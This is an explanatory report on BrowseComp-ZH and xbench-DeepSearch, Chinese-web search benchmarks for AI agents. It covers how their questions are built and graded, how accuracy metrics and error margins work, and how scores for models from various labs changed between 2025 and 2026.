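# Scores on BrowseComp-ZH, xbench-DeepSearch and domain search benchmarks, 2025–2026

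## How a deep-search benchmark produces a score

A deep-search benchmark is a set of questions with short, checkable answers that take many steps of web searching to find. Researchers give the questions to an AI agent, here a language model that can search the web and open pages. The agent's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. AI companies quote these scores when they release a new agent, and academic groups use them to compare training methods.

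BrowseComp, the best-known set, is in English. Two main sets cover the Chinese web. BrowseComp-ZH, from April 2025, has 289 questions. xbench-DeepSearch has 100 questions in each of its two editions, DS-2505 (May 2025) and DS-2510 (October 2025). Other sets test professional search in finance, medicine, recruiting and marketing.

### Questions written backwards

The usual method for writing these questions, called reverse design, comes from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in April 2025. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a later benchmark paper, a writer started with a known fact, which would be the answer, and added conditions until only that fact satisfied them all. The writer then ran up to five simple searches to check that none revealed the answer, and confirmed that strong models of the day, including OpenAI's own deep-research agent, could not answer the question.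 If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions.

The method relies on answers being harder to find than to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by BrowseComp's first author, Jason Wei, gives sudoku as an example, since solving a grid means trying many candidates but checking a finished one is trivial. In a reverse-designed question, the conditions serve the same purpose as the sudoku rules, because a proposed answer can be checked against them.

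A question may have more than one correct answer, because the writer knows that the chosen fact meets every condition but cannot be sure that nothing else on the web does. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer set in the same style, used several language models to propose other answers and people to check whether any of them also fitted. Its entry test for question writers suggests how hard the original BrowseComp questions are for people. Applicants had to attempt ten of them, spending at least two hours before giving up, and needed only two correct answers to qualify.

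### One question, from prompt to verdict

Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-ZH*, applied reverse design to Chinese and discarded candidate questions that were too easy or ambiguous. One published sample asks for the name of a form of traditional Chinese painting. The clues are that it began in the Yuan dynasty, was popular in the late Qing and, according to legend, was invented by a famous painter after drinking. In addition, a province added it to its list of intangible cultural heritage between 2010 and 2015, and its painters must know many painting techniques and write several styles of script. The reference answer is 锦灰堆 (*jinhuidui*), which the benchmark translates as "Heaps of Brocade and Ash".

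Someone who already has the name 锦灰堆 can confirm the answer by reading a page or two about it, but finding the name means searching from clues about two dynasties, a drunken painter and an unnamed province.

A test starts with a prompt containing the question and an instruction about the form of the reply. BrowseComp-ZH requires an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The agent then enters a ReAct loop, in which the model writes out its reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. The original version, in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), used a Wikipedia interface that let the model search for an entry, look up a phrase in it or finish with an answer. On a fact-checking test the loop scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning without lookups, but on multi-step questions it scored slightly lower, at 27.4% against 29.4%. Uninformative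 searches accounted for 23% of the failures that Yao and colleagues examined.

Current agents use the same loop but search the open web instead of Wikipedia. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025) describes an Alibaba agent with a search tool that returns the top Google results and a "visit" tool that summarizes a page with respect to a goal the model supplies. The agent can also run code and search academic papers.

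The painting sample comes without a search log, so the following run is made up. The model starts with the heritage list, which seems the easiest clue to search, and looks for painting forms on provincial lists. The results are mostly about landscape schools. It opens one page, finds nothing, and reasons that a picture requiring many techniques and scripts might imitate a jumble of other works. It searches for that and finds the name 锦灰堆. The model opens a page about it, confirms the Yuan origin and the drinking story, runs one more search for the provincial listing, and answers.

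That is three searches and two page visits. Real runs tend to be longer. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the median run used between 14 and 33 searches, depending on the agent. Testers limit how long a run can get. The Tongyi team allowed 128 tool calls per question. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, the MiroMind Team (2026) allowed its agents 300 turns on BrowseComp-ZH and, if they produced no valid answer, up to five restarts with only the original question. Long runs also need context management, meaning rules for dropping, summarising or restarting the record of a search when it outgrows what the model can read at once. MiroMind's agents keep all their earlier reasoning but only the five latest tool results.

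The final answer then goes to an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether it matches the reference. A character-by-character comparison would reject 錦灰堆, the same name in traditional characters, as well as a correct English translation. *SearchGym* (2026) justifies using a judge on the grounds that equivalence in meaning should count for more than identical strings. Zhou and colleagues adopted BrowseComp's grading prompt. Under this prompt, the judge extracts the final answer from the reply, compares it with the reference, explains any meaningful difference and outputs yes or no. The judge must not try to solve the question or argue for another answer, but it may accept a small margin of error for numbers.

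For each question, the judge compares only the agent's final answer with the reference answer and gives one point or none. A name the model remembered from training therefore counts as much as one it traced through twenty pages.

It is unclear how often judges err on deep-search answers, and the nearest evidence comes from other kinds of question. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of little-known facts, the judge agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of replies. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found 88.3% agreement on legal questions. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. The judge's score would therefore be 62.1%, compared with 72.0% under human grading. Some of the rejected legal answers were right but vague. Deep-search answers, such as names and dates, leave less room for vagueness, so judges probably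 grade them more accurately.

### What a score belongs to

The model is the trained network. The harness is the software around it that supplies search tools, step limits and memory handling during a test. A product, such as a chat service with a search button, combines a model with a harness that its owner has chosen. A published score may belong to any of the three, and the difference can be large. In the first BrowseComp-ZH results, the model DeepSeek-R1 got 23.2% without web access, while DeepSeek's chat product got 7.6% with its reasoning mode and web search switched on. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable pages overrode more accurate knowledge the model already had. They also note that the product searched only once per question.

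Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an outsider can check its score by rerunning it with a different harness and a different judge. A proprietary system is available only through its owner's service, and outsiders have to test it as the owner provides it. To test the search products, Zhou and colleagues had people enter the questions by hand and record the replies.

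Chinese labs make both open and proprietary systems, so comparing the two kinds is not the same as comparing China with the United States. Alibaba appears in the BrowseComp-ZH results with an open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a closed one, Qwen2.5-MAX. ByteDance's search product Doubao is proprietary. DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, but its chat product is a service that only DeepSeek runs.

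### One attempt, an average, or any of several

Agents give different answers on different runs. Suppose a tester runs one agent three times on five questions (the results are invented):

| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | right |
| C | wrong | right | wrong |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| E | right | right | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | **60%** | **60%** | **40%** |

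Pass@1 is the accuracy of one attempt, so here it is 60% or 40%, depending on the run. Avg@3 is the mean accuracy over the three runs, which is 8 right answers out of 15, or 53%. Pass@3 is the share of questions that the agent solved at least once. D is the only question it missed in all three runs, so pass@3 is 80%.

For values of *k* below the number of runs there is a standard estimate, which *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) sets out. If the agent solves a question in *c* of *n* runs, then for that question

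pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs picked at random are all failures. With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the five questions get 1, 1, 2/3, 0 and 1, so pass@2 is 73%. With *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, and averaging over questions gives the same 53% as avg@3.

Reports of "Pass@1" don't always measure the same thing. *PrimeSeeker* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the label for the mean of three runs, which is the same as avg@3. The Tongyi team uses it for the best of three runs. In the table above, the first definition gives 53% and the second 60%.

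Pass@*k* needs more caution. It credits the agent with a question if any of its *k* attempts succeeded, but a user with three different answers and no reference answer cannot tell which is correct. Peng and colleagues accordingly describe their Pass@3 as "oracle solution coverage". On BrowseComp-ZH, the Tongyi agent has an avg@3 of 46.7% and a pass@3 of 63.7%. If two labs tested this same agent and one reported pass@3 while the other reported avg@3, the first lab's agent would appear to lead by 17 points.

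### How much of a score is luck

Benchmark questions are a sample. Someone could have written 289 other questions of the same kind, and an agent would have done a little better or worse on those. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark as a random draw from an imaginary, endless supply of similar questions. For a single run with a share *p* of right answers on *n* questions, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is

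√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

and a 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For 70% on BrowseComp-ZH the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 289), or 2.7 points, and the margin is about 5 points either way. For 75% on one edition of xbench-DeepSearch, with its 100 questions, the margin is about 8.5 points. On the full English BrowseComp, 70% would carry a margin of only 2.5.

Even these margins are slightly too narrow for small question sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of benchmarks and found that with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails more visibly near the top of the scale, where 97 right answers out of 100 give a range of 93.7% to 100.3%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives 91.5% to 99.0%.

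A score varies partly because the agent behaves differently from run to run and partly because of which questions are in the set. Averaging over *k* runs (avg@*k*) reduces only the first kind of variation. Miller works through a case in which the agent's chance of answering each question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, where even unlimited runs would remove only two thirds of the variance. For 100 questions and an average score of 50%, his formula gives a margin of error of 9.8 points for one run, 7.3 for avg@3 and 6.3 for avg@8, with a lower limit of 5.7 however many runs are averaged.

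*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that run-to-run noise is the only kind that matters to someone who cares about one specific set of questions. But DS-2510 scores are usually used to claim that one agent searches better than another, and for that claim, the noise from the choice of its 100 questions matters too.

Two systems can be compared more precisely when they have answered the same questions. Suppose one gets 70 out of 100 and the other 80. If the results are treated as separate, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of 11.9 points, so it could be due to chance. Now suppose the results are compared question by question, and both systems solved 67 questions, both failed 17, only the stronger system solved 13, and only the weaker one solved 3. Because the systems had the same result on 84 questions, the margin falls to 7.6 points, and the lead is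 unlikely to be due to chance. In Wang's example, a programming test with 164 questions, pairing results in this way and averaging over runs together cut the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

A paired comparison requires knowing which questions each system answered correctly, and a results table with one percentage per system does not show this. When only the percentages are available, two systems that score around 75% in single runs on 100 questions must differ by about 12 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

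## BrowseComp-ZH: construction and scores since April 2025

Zhou and colleagues wrote new questions in Chinese for BrowseComp-ZH instead of translating OpenAI's English BrowseComp questions, which would have been easier. The group came from several universities and companies, including Peking University and Alibaba.

### Why the authors did not translate

Questions translated into Chinese tend to read unnaturally and often use phrases that Chinese pages don't. English searches often lead to Wikipedia or IMDb, the film database, but according to Zhou and colleagues, the Chinese web either lacks equivalents or organises them very differently. Some translated questions also become too easy because a plain keyword search can answer them.

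Searching the Chinese web also has its own difficulties. Information is scattered across Baidu Baike (an online encyclopedia), Zhihu (a question-and-answer site), government portals and other platforms. These sites may use different names for the same thing, and search engines often fail to index specialised pages. Chinese writers leave out words that a reader can infer from context, which makes keyword searches less reliable.

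These arguments are plausible, but Zhou and colleagues did not test them. They did not run a translated version of BrowseComp alongside their own set, so nobody knows how much difference it makes to write the questions in Chinese from the start. They also say that English benchmarks overlook censorship on the Chinese web, but none of their experiments isolates its effect.

One published sample of a native question asks for the title of a well-known television drama, using three clues about its cast. The actress in the second female role entered show business in 1993, the female lead's current husband comes from Huzhou in Zhejiang province, and the male lead appeared on the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's New Year show, "six years later". The answer is 父母爱情, which the benchmark translates as "Love of Parents". The question doesn't name the actors or say what the six years count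 from. An agent has to search biographies of Chinese actors, which English-language film sites cover thinly. The clue about the current husband would also become false if the couple divorced.

### From 480 drafts to 289 questions

Ten annotators wrote the questions. All had a master's degree or doctorate and long experience with language models and web search. Each chose at least five topics from a list of 11 and picked facts that anyone could verify without interpretation, such as names, dates, titles and institutions. They then wrote a question with each fact as its answer, usually combining at least two kinds of condition, such as a period and a place. Every question needed at least one authoritative web page connecting the clues to the answer.

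The writers tried each question on Baidu, Bing and Google, using three keyword combinations on each. If the answer appeared on the first page of results in any of the nine searches, they revised the question or added conditions. They also gave the questions to GPT-4o and DeepSeek with web search switched on, and made a question harder if both systems kept finding the answer easily. This produced 480 draft questions.

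The annotators next attempted one another's questions, using search engines but no language models. They discarded the 76 whose answers they found within ten minutes, which left 404.

The last check was for questions with more than one correct answer. Zhou and colleagues took the 404 questions that had passed every difficulty test and ran the systems that did best on them: OpenAI's deep-research agent, Perplexity, Doubao, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Annotators then looked for answers that differed from the reference but still met every condition. They found such answers for 115 questions, more than a quarter of the total, and removed those questions, leaving 289. Annotators could find a second answer only if one of the systems proposed it, and Zhou and colleagues accept that they cannot fully guarantee uniqueness.

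Using AI systems to filter questions may have slightly biased the first results. When an agent gave a valid alternative answer, the annotators removed the question, which that agent would otherwise have been marked as getting wrong. This probably raised the scores of the five agents used in the last check slightly. The filtering had the opposite effect on GPT-4o and DeepSeek, because the writers had made questions harder when those two could answer them. Zhou and colleagues do not say how many questions they changed for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

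The final questions are mostly 60 to 90 Chinese characters long, with answers of 5 to 10 characters. Film and television make up 15.6% of the set, art 13.8%, geography 12.8%, music 11.1%, history 10.0% and medicine 9.0%. Technology, sports and video games account for most of the rest. Only 3.5% of the questions (about ten) concern policy and law, and 2.4% (about seven) concern academic papers. A high score is therefore mainly evidence that an agent can find facts about Chinese culture, entertainment and geography, and only weak evidence that it can do legal or scholarly research.

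### The first results

Zhou and colleagues tested 24 systems. Fifteen were models without web access, seven of them open-weight and eight proprietary. Their scores are closed-book, meaning the models answered only from what they learned in training. The other nine were search products or different modes of the same product. GPT-4o graded the models' answers, and people graded the answers from the search products, which followed formatting instructions less reliably. The table shows the main results.

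| Type of system | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search product, several rounds of search | OpenAI DeepResearch | 42.9% |
| | Doubao (Deep Search) | 26.0% |
| | Perplexity (Research) | 22.6% |
| Search product, one round of search | Yuanbao | 12.2% |
| | Kimi (Deep Think) | 8.0% |
| | DeepSeek (Deep Think) | 7.6% |
| Proprietary model, closed-book | o1 | 29.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% |
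| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.7% |
| | GPT-4o | 6.2% |
| Open-weight model, closed-book | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.2% |
| | Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 13.2% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 8.7% |
| | Llama 4 | 4.8% |

OpenAI DeepResearch led by almost 14 points, far more than chance would explain on 289 questions. The order of the next five systems, from o1 at 29.1% to Perplexity at 22.6%, is uncertain because gaps of less than about seven points in that range could plausibly be due to chance.

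Zhou and colleagues conclude that search products did best overall, followed by proprietary models and then open-weight ones. Their average scores were 17.3%, 14.4% and 10.8% respectively. But the search products' lead depends on DeepResearch. Without it, their average is 14.1%, about the same as that of the proprietary models working from memory. DeepResearch was also the only search product to beat o1, which had no web access. A strong model could evidently recognise some answers from the clues alone, even though the writers had designed the questions for searching.

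Models trained to reason at length before answering scored much higher than those without such training. DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% against 8.7% for DeepSeek-V3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.3% against 6.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning. Qwen3-235B provides the cleanest comparison, scoring 13.2% with its thinking mode on and 8.0% with it off. That gain of about five points is much smaller than the gaps in the other pairs, and is only just outside the margin of error for two separate runs.

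Repeated searching also seemed to help. The three products that searched in several rounds scored between 22.6% and 42.9%, and the three that searched once scored between 7.6% and 12.2%. These products run on different models, so the number of searches cannot explain the whole gap. Doubao's two modes are a closer comparison because they come from the same company. Its Deep Search mode scored 26.0% and its standard mode scored 18.7%.

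Zhou and colleagues also measured how well the systems' stated confidence matched their accuracy. They sorted the answers into five bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers. This average, the calibration error, was 9% for DeepResearch and between 37% and 80% for every other system. Users could therefore judge which answers to trust from DeepResearch's stated confidence, but not from that of most other systems. Zhou and colleagues write that adding search increases calibration error, and it rose from 59% to 65% for DeepSeek-R1, but DeepResearch, which had the lowest error, is also a search product.

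### Why DeepSeek did worse with web search

The strangest result of the launch was that DeepSeek's search product scored 7.6%, while its R1 model scored 23.2%. Zhou and colleagues blamed unreliable web pages but ran no experiment to test this hypothesis.

The percentages correspond to 67 correct answers without search and 22 with it, so the product must have missed at least 45 questions that the model had answered correctly from memory. DeepSeek's standard mode also scored lower (4.8%) than the company's non-reasoning model did from memory (8.7%), so a problem specific to R1's reasoning is unlikely to be the whole cause of the drop.

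Other differences between the two tests could have contributed. Models without web access were prompted to give a concrete answer from their own knowledge and not to refuse. The prompt for search products had no such instruction, so a product that found nothing useful had less reason to guess. The writers had also used DeepSeek with web search, along with GPT-4o, to identify questions that were too easy. They revised a question only when both systems could answer it, which limits the effect, but the final set still contains fewer questions that DeepSeek's search could handle than the first drafts did.

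To test the hypothesis directly, a researcher would have to read the pages that the product retrieved for the 45 or more lost questions. The hypothesis would hold if those pages pointed to the wrong answers that the product gave. If the product mostly declined to answer, the prompt would be the more likely cause.

### Scores after the launch

Later scores on BrowseComp-ZH come from company reports and from research groups that collect others' results or rerun the tests. Three collections cover most of the period. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, from March 2026, takes rival systems' scores from technical reports and model cards published by other organisations, which may not own those systems. *SearchArt* (2026), which describes a search agent trained from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, includes a July comparison that separates official scores, unofficial third-party scores and reruns. The most recent comparison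 is in *Glasseek*, from October 2026, for which Pang, Su and colleagues trained small search agents and also tested several larger models with their own harness.

The table below lists systems in order of release. "Third party" means the score did not come from the system's owner, and "rerun" means the score comes from the source's own run of the test.

| Model released | System | Owner | Open weights | Score | Source |
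|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | DeepResearch | OpenAI | No | 42.9% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | No | 65.0% | *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* |
| Sep 2025 | Tongyi DeepResearch | Alibaba | Yes | 46.7% | *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | No | 66.8% | *SearchArt*, third party |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | No | 62.4% | *SearchArt*, third party |
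| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Yes | 65.0% | *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | No | 76.1% | *SearchArt*, third party |
| Dec 2025 | Seed 1.8 | ByteDance | No | 81.3% | *SearchArt* |
| Dec 2025 | GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | Yes | 66.6% | *SearchArt* |
| Feb 2026 | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | Yes | 44.3% | *SearchArt*, rerun |
| Feb 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | Yes | 70.3% | *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* |
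| Feb 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | Yes | 72.7% | *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | No | 74.8% | *SearchArt*, third party |
| Feb 2026 | Seed 2.0 Pro | ByteDance | No | 82.4% | *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* |
| Mar 2026 | MiroThinker-1.7 | MiroMind | Yes | 75.3% | *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* |
| Mar 2026 | MiroThinker-H1 | MiroMind | No | 84.4% | *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | Yes | 60.2% | *SearchArt*, rerun |
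| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Yes | 85.4% | Pang and colleagues, rerun |
| By Jul 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Yes | 69.6% | Pang and colleagues, rerun |
| Oct 2026 | Glasseeker-9B | Pang and colleagues | Yes | 64.0% | Pang and colleagues |

Other published scores for these systems include 63% for GPT-5 in *SearchArt* and 60.2% for Gemini 3 Pro in the comparison by Pang and colleagues.

The table leaves out two doubtful entries from *SearchArt*. *SearchArt* lists an official score of 75.3% for GPT-5.4, but the March collection has no score for that model and lists 75.3% for MiroThinker-1.7, so *SearchArt*'s later figure may be a copying error. *SearchArt* also lists 62.3% for both Kimi K2 and its successor K2.5, and the March collection has no score for K2.5 either.

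Public leaderboards can miss the highest published scores, so they are not a reliable substitute for these papers. In May 2026 LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed 13 models on BrowseComp-ZH, with Qwen3.5-397B in first place at 70.3%. All 13 scores came from the models' own developers. Scores of 82.4% for Seed 2.0 Pro and 84.4% for MiroThinker-H1 were already public by then, so the site's top score was about 14 points below the record.

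### When scores rose fastest and who led

The best score on BrowseComp-ZH rose from 42.9% at the launch in April 2025 to 81.3% for Seed 1.8, which ByteDance released on 18 December according to LLM Reference, a model directory. In the following ten months it rose by only another four points.

Scores rose more slowly after December 2025 partly because a system at 81% can gain at most 19 more points. But errors also fell more slowly proportionally. The lowest error rate fell by two thirds between April and December 2025, from 57% to 19%, and then by about a fifth, to just under 15%, by October 2026.

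OpenAI led through most of 2025, first with DeepResearch and then with GPT-5, which scored 22 points higher. These dates are approximate because the table gives each model's release month, and testers may have run the model on the benchmark later with better search tools. Gemini 3 Pro's 66.8% in November is too close to GPT-5's 65.0% to count as a change of leader.

In December, ByteDance took the lead with Seed1.8. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) includes BrowseComp-ZH among the model's search tests, which the company ran in the longest of four thinking modes. GPT-5.2, released the same month, scored five points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. ByteDance's next model, Seed 2.0 Pro, reached 82.4% in February 2026.

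MiroMind, a company that specialises in research agents, took the top score in March with 84.4% for MiroThinker-H1. H1 runs on MiroThinker-1.7, whose weights are public, but H1 is available only as an online service. It scores nine points higher than MiroThinker-1.7 because of an added mode that checks its intermediate steps and final answer. Both scores are averages of three runs.

The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest score so far, 85.4%, measured by Pang and colleagues in October. It leads by only one point, or about three questions. The four highest scores, from 81.3% to 85.4%, are close enough that their order could be due to chance. When two systems in this range are tested separately, their scores must differ by about six points to be clearly distinguishable.

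DeepSeek did not run this test, but other scores from the same harness make it unlikely that an unusually generous setup inflated V4-Pro's result. Pang and colleagues got 69.6% for GLM-5.2, lower than the official 72.7% for the older GLM-5, and 52.1% for Qwen3.6-27B. They also blocked the pages and repositories known to host benchmark answers, so V4-Pro could not look up the answers there.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller version of the same model, scored much lower, at 60.2%, and this result needs a similar check. On the English BrowseComp, the official scores are 73.2% for Flash and 83.4% for the larger version, a difference of ten points. On BrowseComp-ZH the difference is 25 points, and the scores come from two different harnesses. Model size probably explains only part of that difference. MiniMax-M2.5 fits the same pattern, with an official score of 76.3% on BrowseComp but just 44.3% on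 BrowseComp-ZH in tests run for *SearchArt*. Both reruns are better read as results for one particular setup than as the most the models can do.

Open-weight models improved fastest in the autumn of 2025, from 46.7% for Tongyi DeepResearch in September to 65.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December. The best open-weight score then rose in smaller steps, through GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5, to 75.3% for MiroThinker-1.7 in March 2026. V4-Pro came out a month later, but its BrowseComp-ZH score did not appear until October.

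### Chinese labs have no clear home advantage

The published scores show no pattern of Chinese companies doing better on questions about the Chinese web than on English ones, or of American companies doing worse. The table compares scores on the two benchmarks, taken from *SearchArt* and *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*. Where there are two English scores, the first is without context management and the second is with it.

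| System | Owner's country | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 54.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 65.8% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 59.2% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 67.8% | 62.4% |
| Seed 1.8 | China | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | China | 77.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| GLM-5 | China | 62.0% / 75.9% | 72.7% |
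| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 51.4% / 67.6% | 65.0% |

Both OpenAI models scored about ten points higher on the Chinese set than on the English one, and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost eight points higher. ByteDance's models also scored higher on the Chinese set, but Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored eight points lower. Which company trained a model is therefore a poor predictor of which set it will score higher on.

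Whether a model does better in Chinese or English sometimes depends on which English score is used. DeepSeek-V3.2's 65.0% in Chinese is slightly below its English score with context management, but almost 14 points above its English score without it. The choice of English score also determines the direction of the difference for GLM-5. A fair comparison would need the same harness and the same rules for long searches on both sets.

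MiroMind used the same turn limit on both benchmarks, and its scores are closer together. MiroThinker-1.7 scored 74.0% in English and 75.3% in Chinese, and H1 scored 88.2% and 84.4%. These results come from one company's agents, but they suggest that search skill carries over well between the two languages.

### Smaller models reached earlier records

Since the end of 2025, progress has been easier to see among small models than among the top scorers. Pang and colleagues trained two agents. The smaller one, Glasseeker-4B, has 4 billion parameters and scored 42.9%, the same as OpenAI DeepResearch's leading score 18 months earlier. Glasseeker-9B scored 64.0%, roughly level with GPT-5. Qwen3.5-9B, the model they trained it from, scored 32.1% in the same harness, so training for search doubled its score.

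MiroThinker-v1.0-8B, an 8-billion-parameter agent from MiroMind, scored 40.2% on BrowseComp-ZH. Apodex-1.0-4B-SFT, with half as many parameters, has a reported score of 63.5%. The 27-billion-parameter agent in *SearchArt* scored 74.4%, up from 62.1% for the model it started from. It beat GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, by less than two points.

Alibaba's own figures for Qwen3.5 also show little benefit from size. LLM Stats lists the versions with 397 billion, 122 billion and 35 billion parameters at 70.3%, 69.9% and 69.5%. The largest and smallest of these differ by about two questions.

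Pang and colleagues claim more for their agent than its BrowseComp-ZH results support. They write in their abstract that the 9-billion-parameter version outperforms leading proprietary agents on almost all the benchmarks they used. On BrowseComp-ZH, it scored 12 points below GPT-5.2 and 18 below Seed 2.0 Pro. It beat Claude Opus 4.5 by less than two points, well within the margin of error, and it led Gemini 3 Pro only if one uses the lower of that model's two published scores.

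### Releases that leave the set out

From spring 2026, major developers published fewer scores on BrowseComp-ZH. DeepSeek is the clearest case. Its V3.2 model has an official score of 65.0%, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report for the next generation, omits the benchmark. The report gives V4-Pro's score on the English BrowseComp, 83.4%, and still includes one Chinese test, Chinese-SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

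Moonshot AI also left out BrowseComp-ZH when it announced its Kimi K3 model in July. The announcement included about 35 results, among them 91.2% on BrowseComp and 95.0 on DeepSearchQA, another search benchmark (Kimi, 2026). None came from a search test built around the Chinese web.

The evidence for other companies is indirect. The July comparison in *SearchArt* has BrowseComp scores but no BrowseComp-ZH scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. An empty cell may mean only that the table omits an existing result. Still, the missing GLM-5.1 score is notable because Z.ai's two earlier models, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, both have official BrowseComp-ZH scores.

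The BrowseComp-ZH scores for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came from third parties, so it may be wrong to say that American companies stopped reporting scores. New American models have often had a score only when someone outside the company tested them.

Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot gives a reason for the omission. A likely reason is that companies want scores they can compare with their competitors'. For BrowseComp, Moonshot copied the scores of two Claude models and two GPT models from pages published by Anthropic and OpenAI. A Chinese lab that reported BrowseComp-ZH would have to test its American rivals' models itself or leave their columns empty. High scores alone would not explain the omission, since Moonshot kept BrowseComp even though K3 answers more than 90% of its questions correctly.

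As a result, the record on BrowseComp-ZH has become less informative about the strongest systems. The proprietary models in Pang and colleagues' October 2026 comparison are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 2.0 Pro, none newer than February. The comparison omits Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July according to *RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents. Its open-weight models are more recent, but they do not include Kimi K3, which has the highest BrowseComp score in Moonshot's own comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore ranks first only among the systems that have been tested, and several of the strongest candidates of 2026 have not been.

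## xbench-DeepSearch: two editions and their scores

BrowseComp-ZH has kept the same questions since its launch. xbench-DeepSearch, the other main benchmark for the Chinese web, was meant to have its questions replaced regularly, and by June 2026 this had happened once. New questions keep a benchmark difficult and make it less likely that models have already seen the answers, but they also make scores hard to compare across editions. An agent that scores 60% on the harder second edition, DS-2510, may be better than one that scored 75% on the first, DS-2505.

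### How a private test became public

xbench belongs to HSG, or HongShan, an investment firm whose former name was Sequoia China. According to HSG's *Introducing xbench*, the firm began monthly tests of AI models after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and started writing its own private questions in March 2023. Early ones included "What is the square root of a banana?" Leading models went from 20–30% to 90–100% on this set in 18 months. HSG brought in harder questions in October 2024, and models came close to perfect scores on those in about six months.

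HSG started a third set in March 2025 and then made xbench public with a paper. *xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark tests agents on professional work, beginning with recruiting and marketing. DeepSearch belongs to a separate track for general abilities, which also includes a science test.

HSG calls itself an independent third party. It also evaluates start-ups as an investor, and it does not disclose in its announcement whether it owns shares in any of the companies it ranks. The official DeepSearch lists show no obvious favouritism, since OpenAI comes first on both. Selective publication is a more likely source of bias. Developers can ask HSG to test their agents, including on confidential questions, and then decide whether to publish the results, which those with poor scores have little reason to do.

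### What the questions look like

Experts prepared the 100 Chinese questions in each edition. According to *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training a small search agent, a typical DS-2510 question combines several conditions, and an agent has to reject candidates that meet only some of them.

In one example run, the question describes a company by, among other things, the year it listed on a stock exchange, its chief financial officer's background and the date of that officer's appointment. The agent first settled on Alibaba, a well-known company that matched only some of the question's conditions. A second copy of the model, assigned to look for evidence against the proposed answer, found that Alibaba failed all three of the conditions above. The agent then switched to VNET, a data-centre company, checked the remaining conditions and answered correctly.

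xbench encrypts the questions before publishing them. This is a defence against contamination, which happens when test questions or answers reach a model through its training data or through pages it finds during the test. A program that collects web pages for a search engine or a training set sees only scrambled text. However, xbench publishes the decryption code in the same repository, because researchers need it to run the test, and asks them not to post the plain text online. Encryption therefore prevents accidental copying but not deliberate misuse. Replacing the questions is the stronger protection, provided it happens often enough.

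### DS-2505: from "65+" to about 82%

The first official list dates from May 2025 and has five entries. xbench reports accuracy as a lower bound. OpenAI's o3 with search came first at "65+", followed by the smaller o4-mini-high at "60+". Doubao's Deep Think mode, Grok-3's DeeperSearch mode and Google's Deep Research with Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored "50+".

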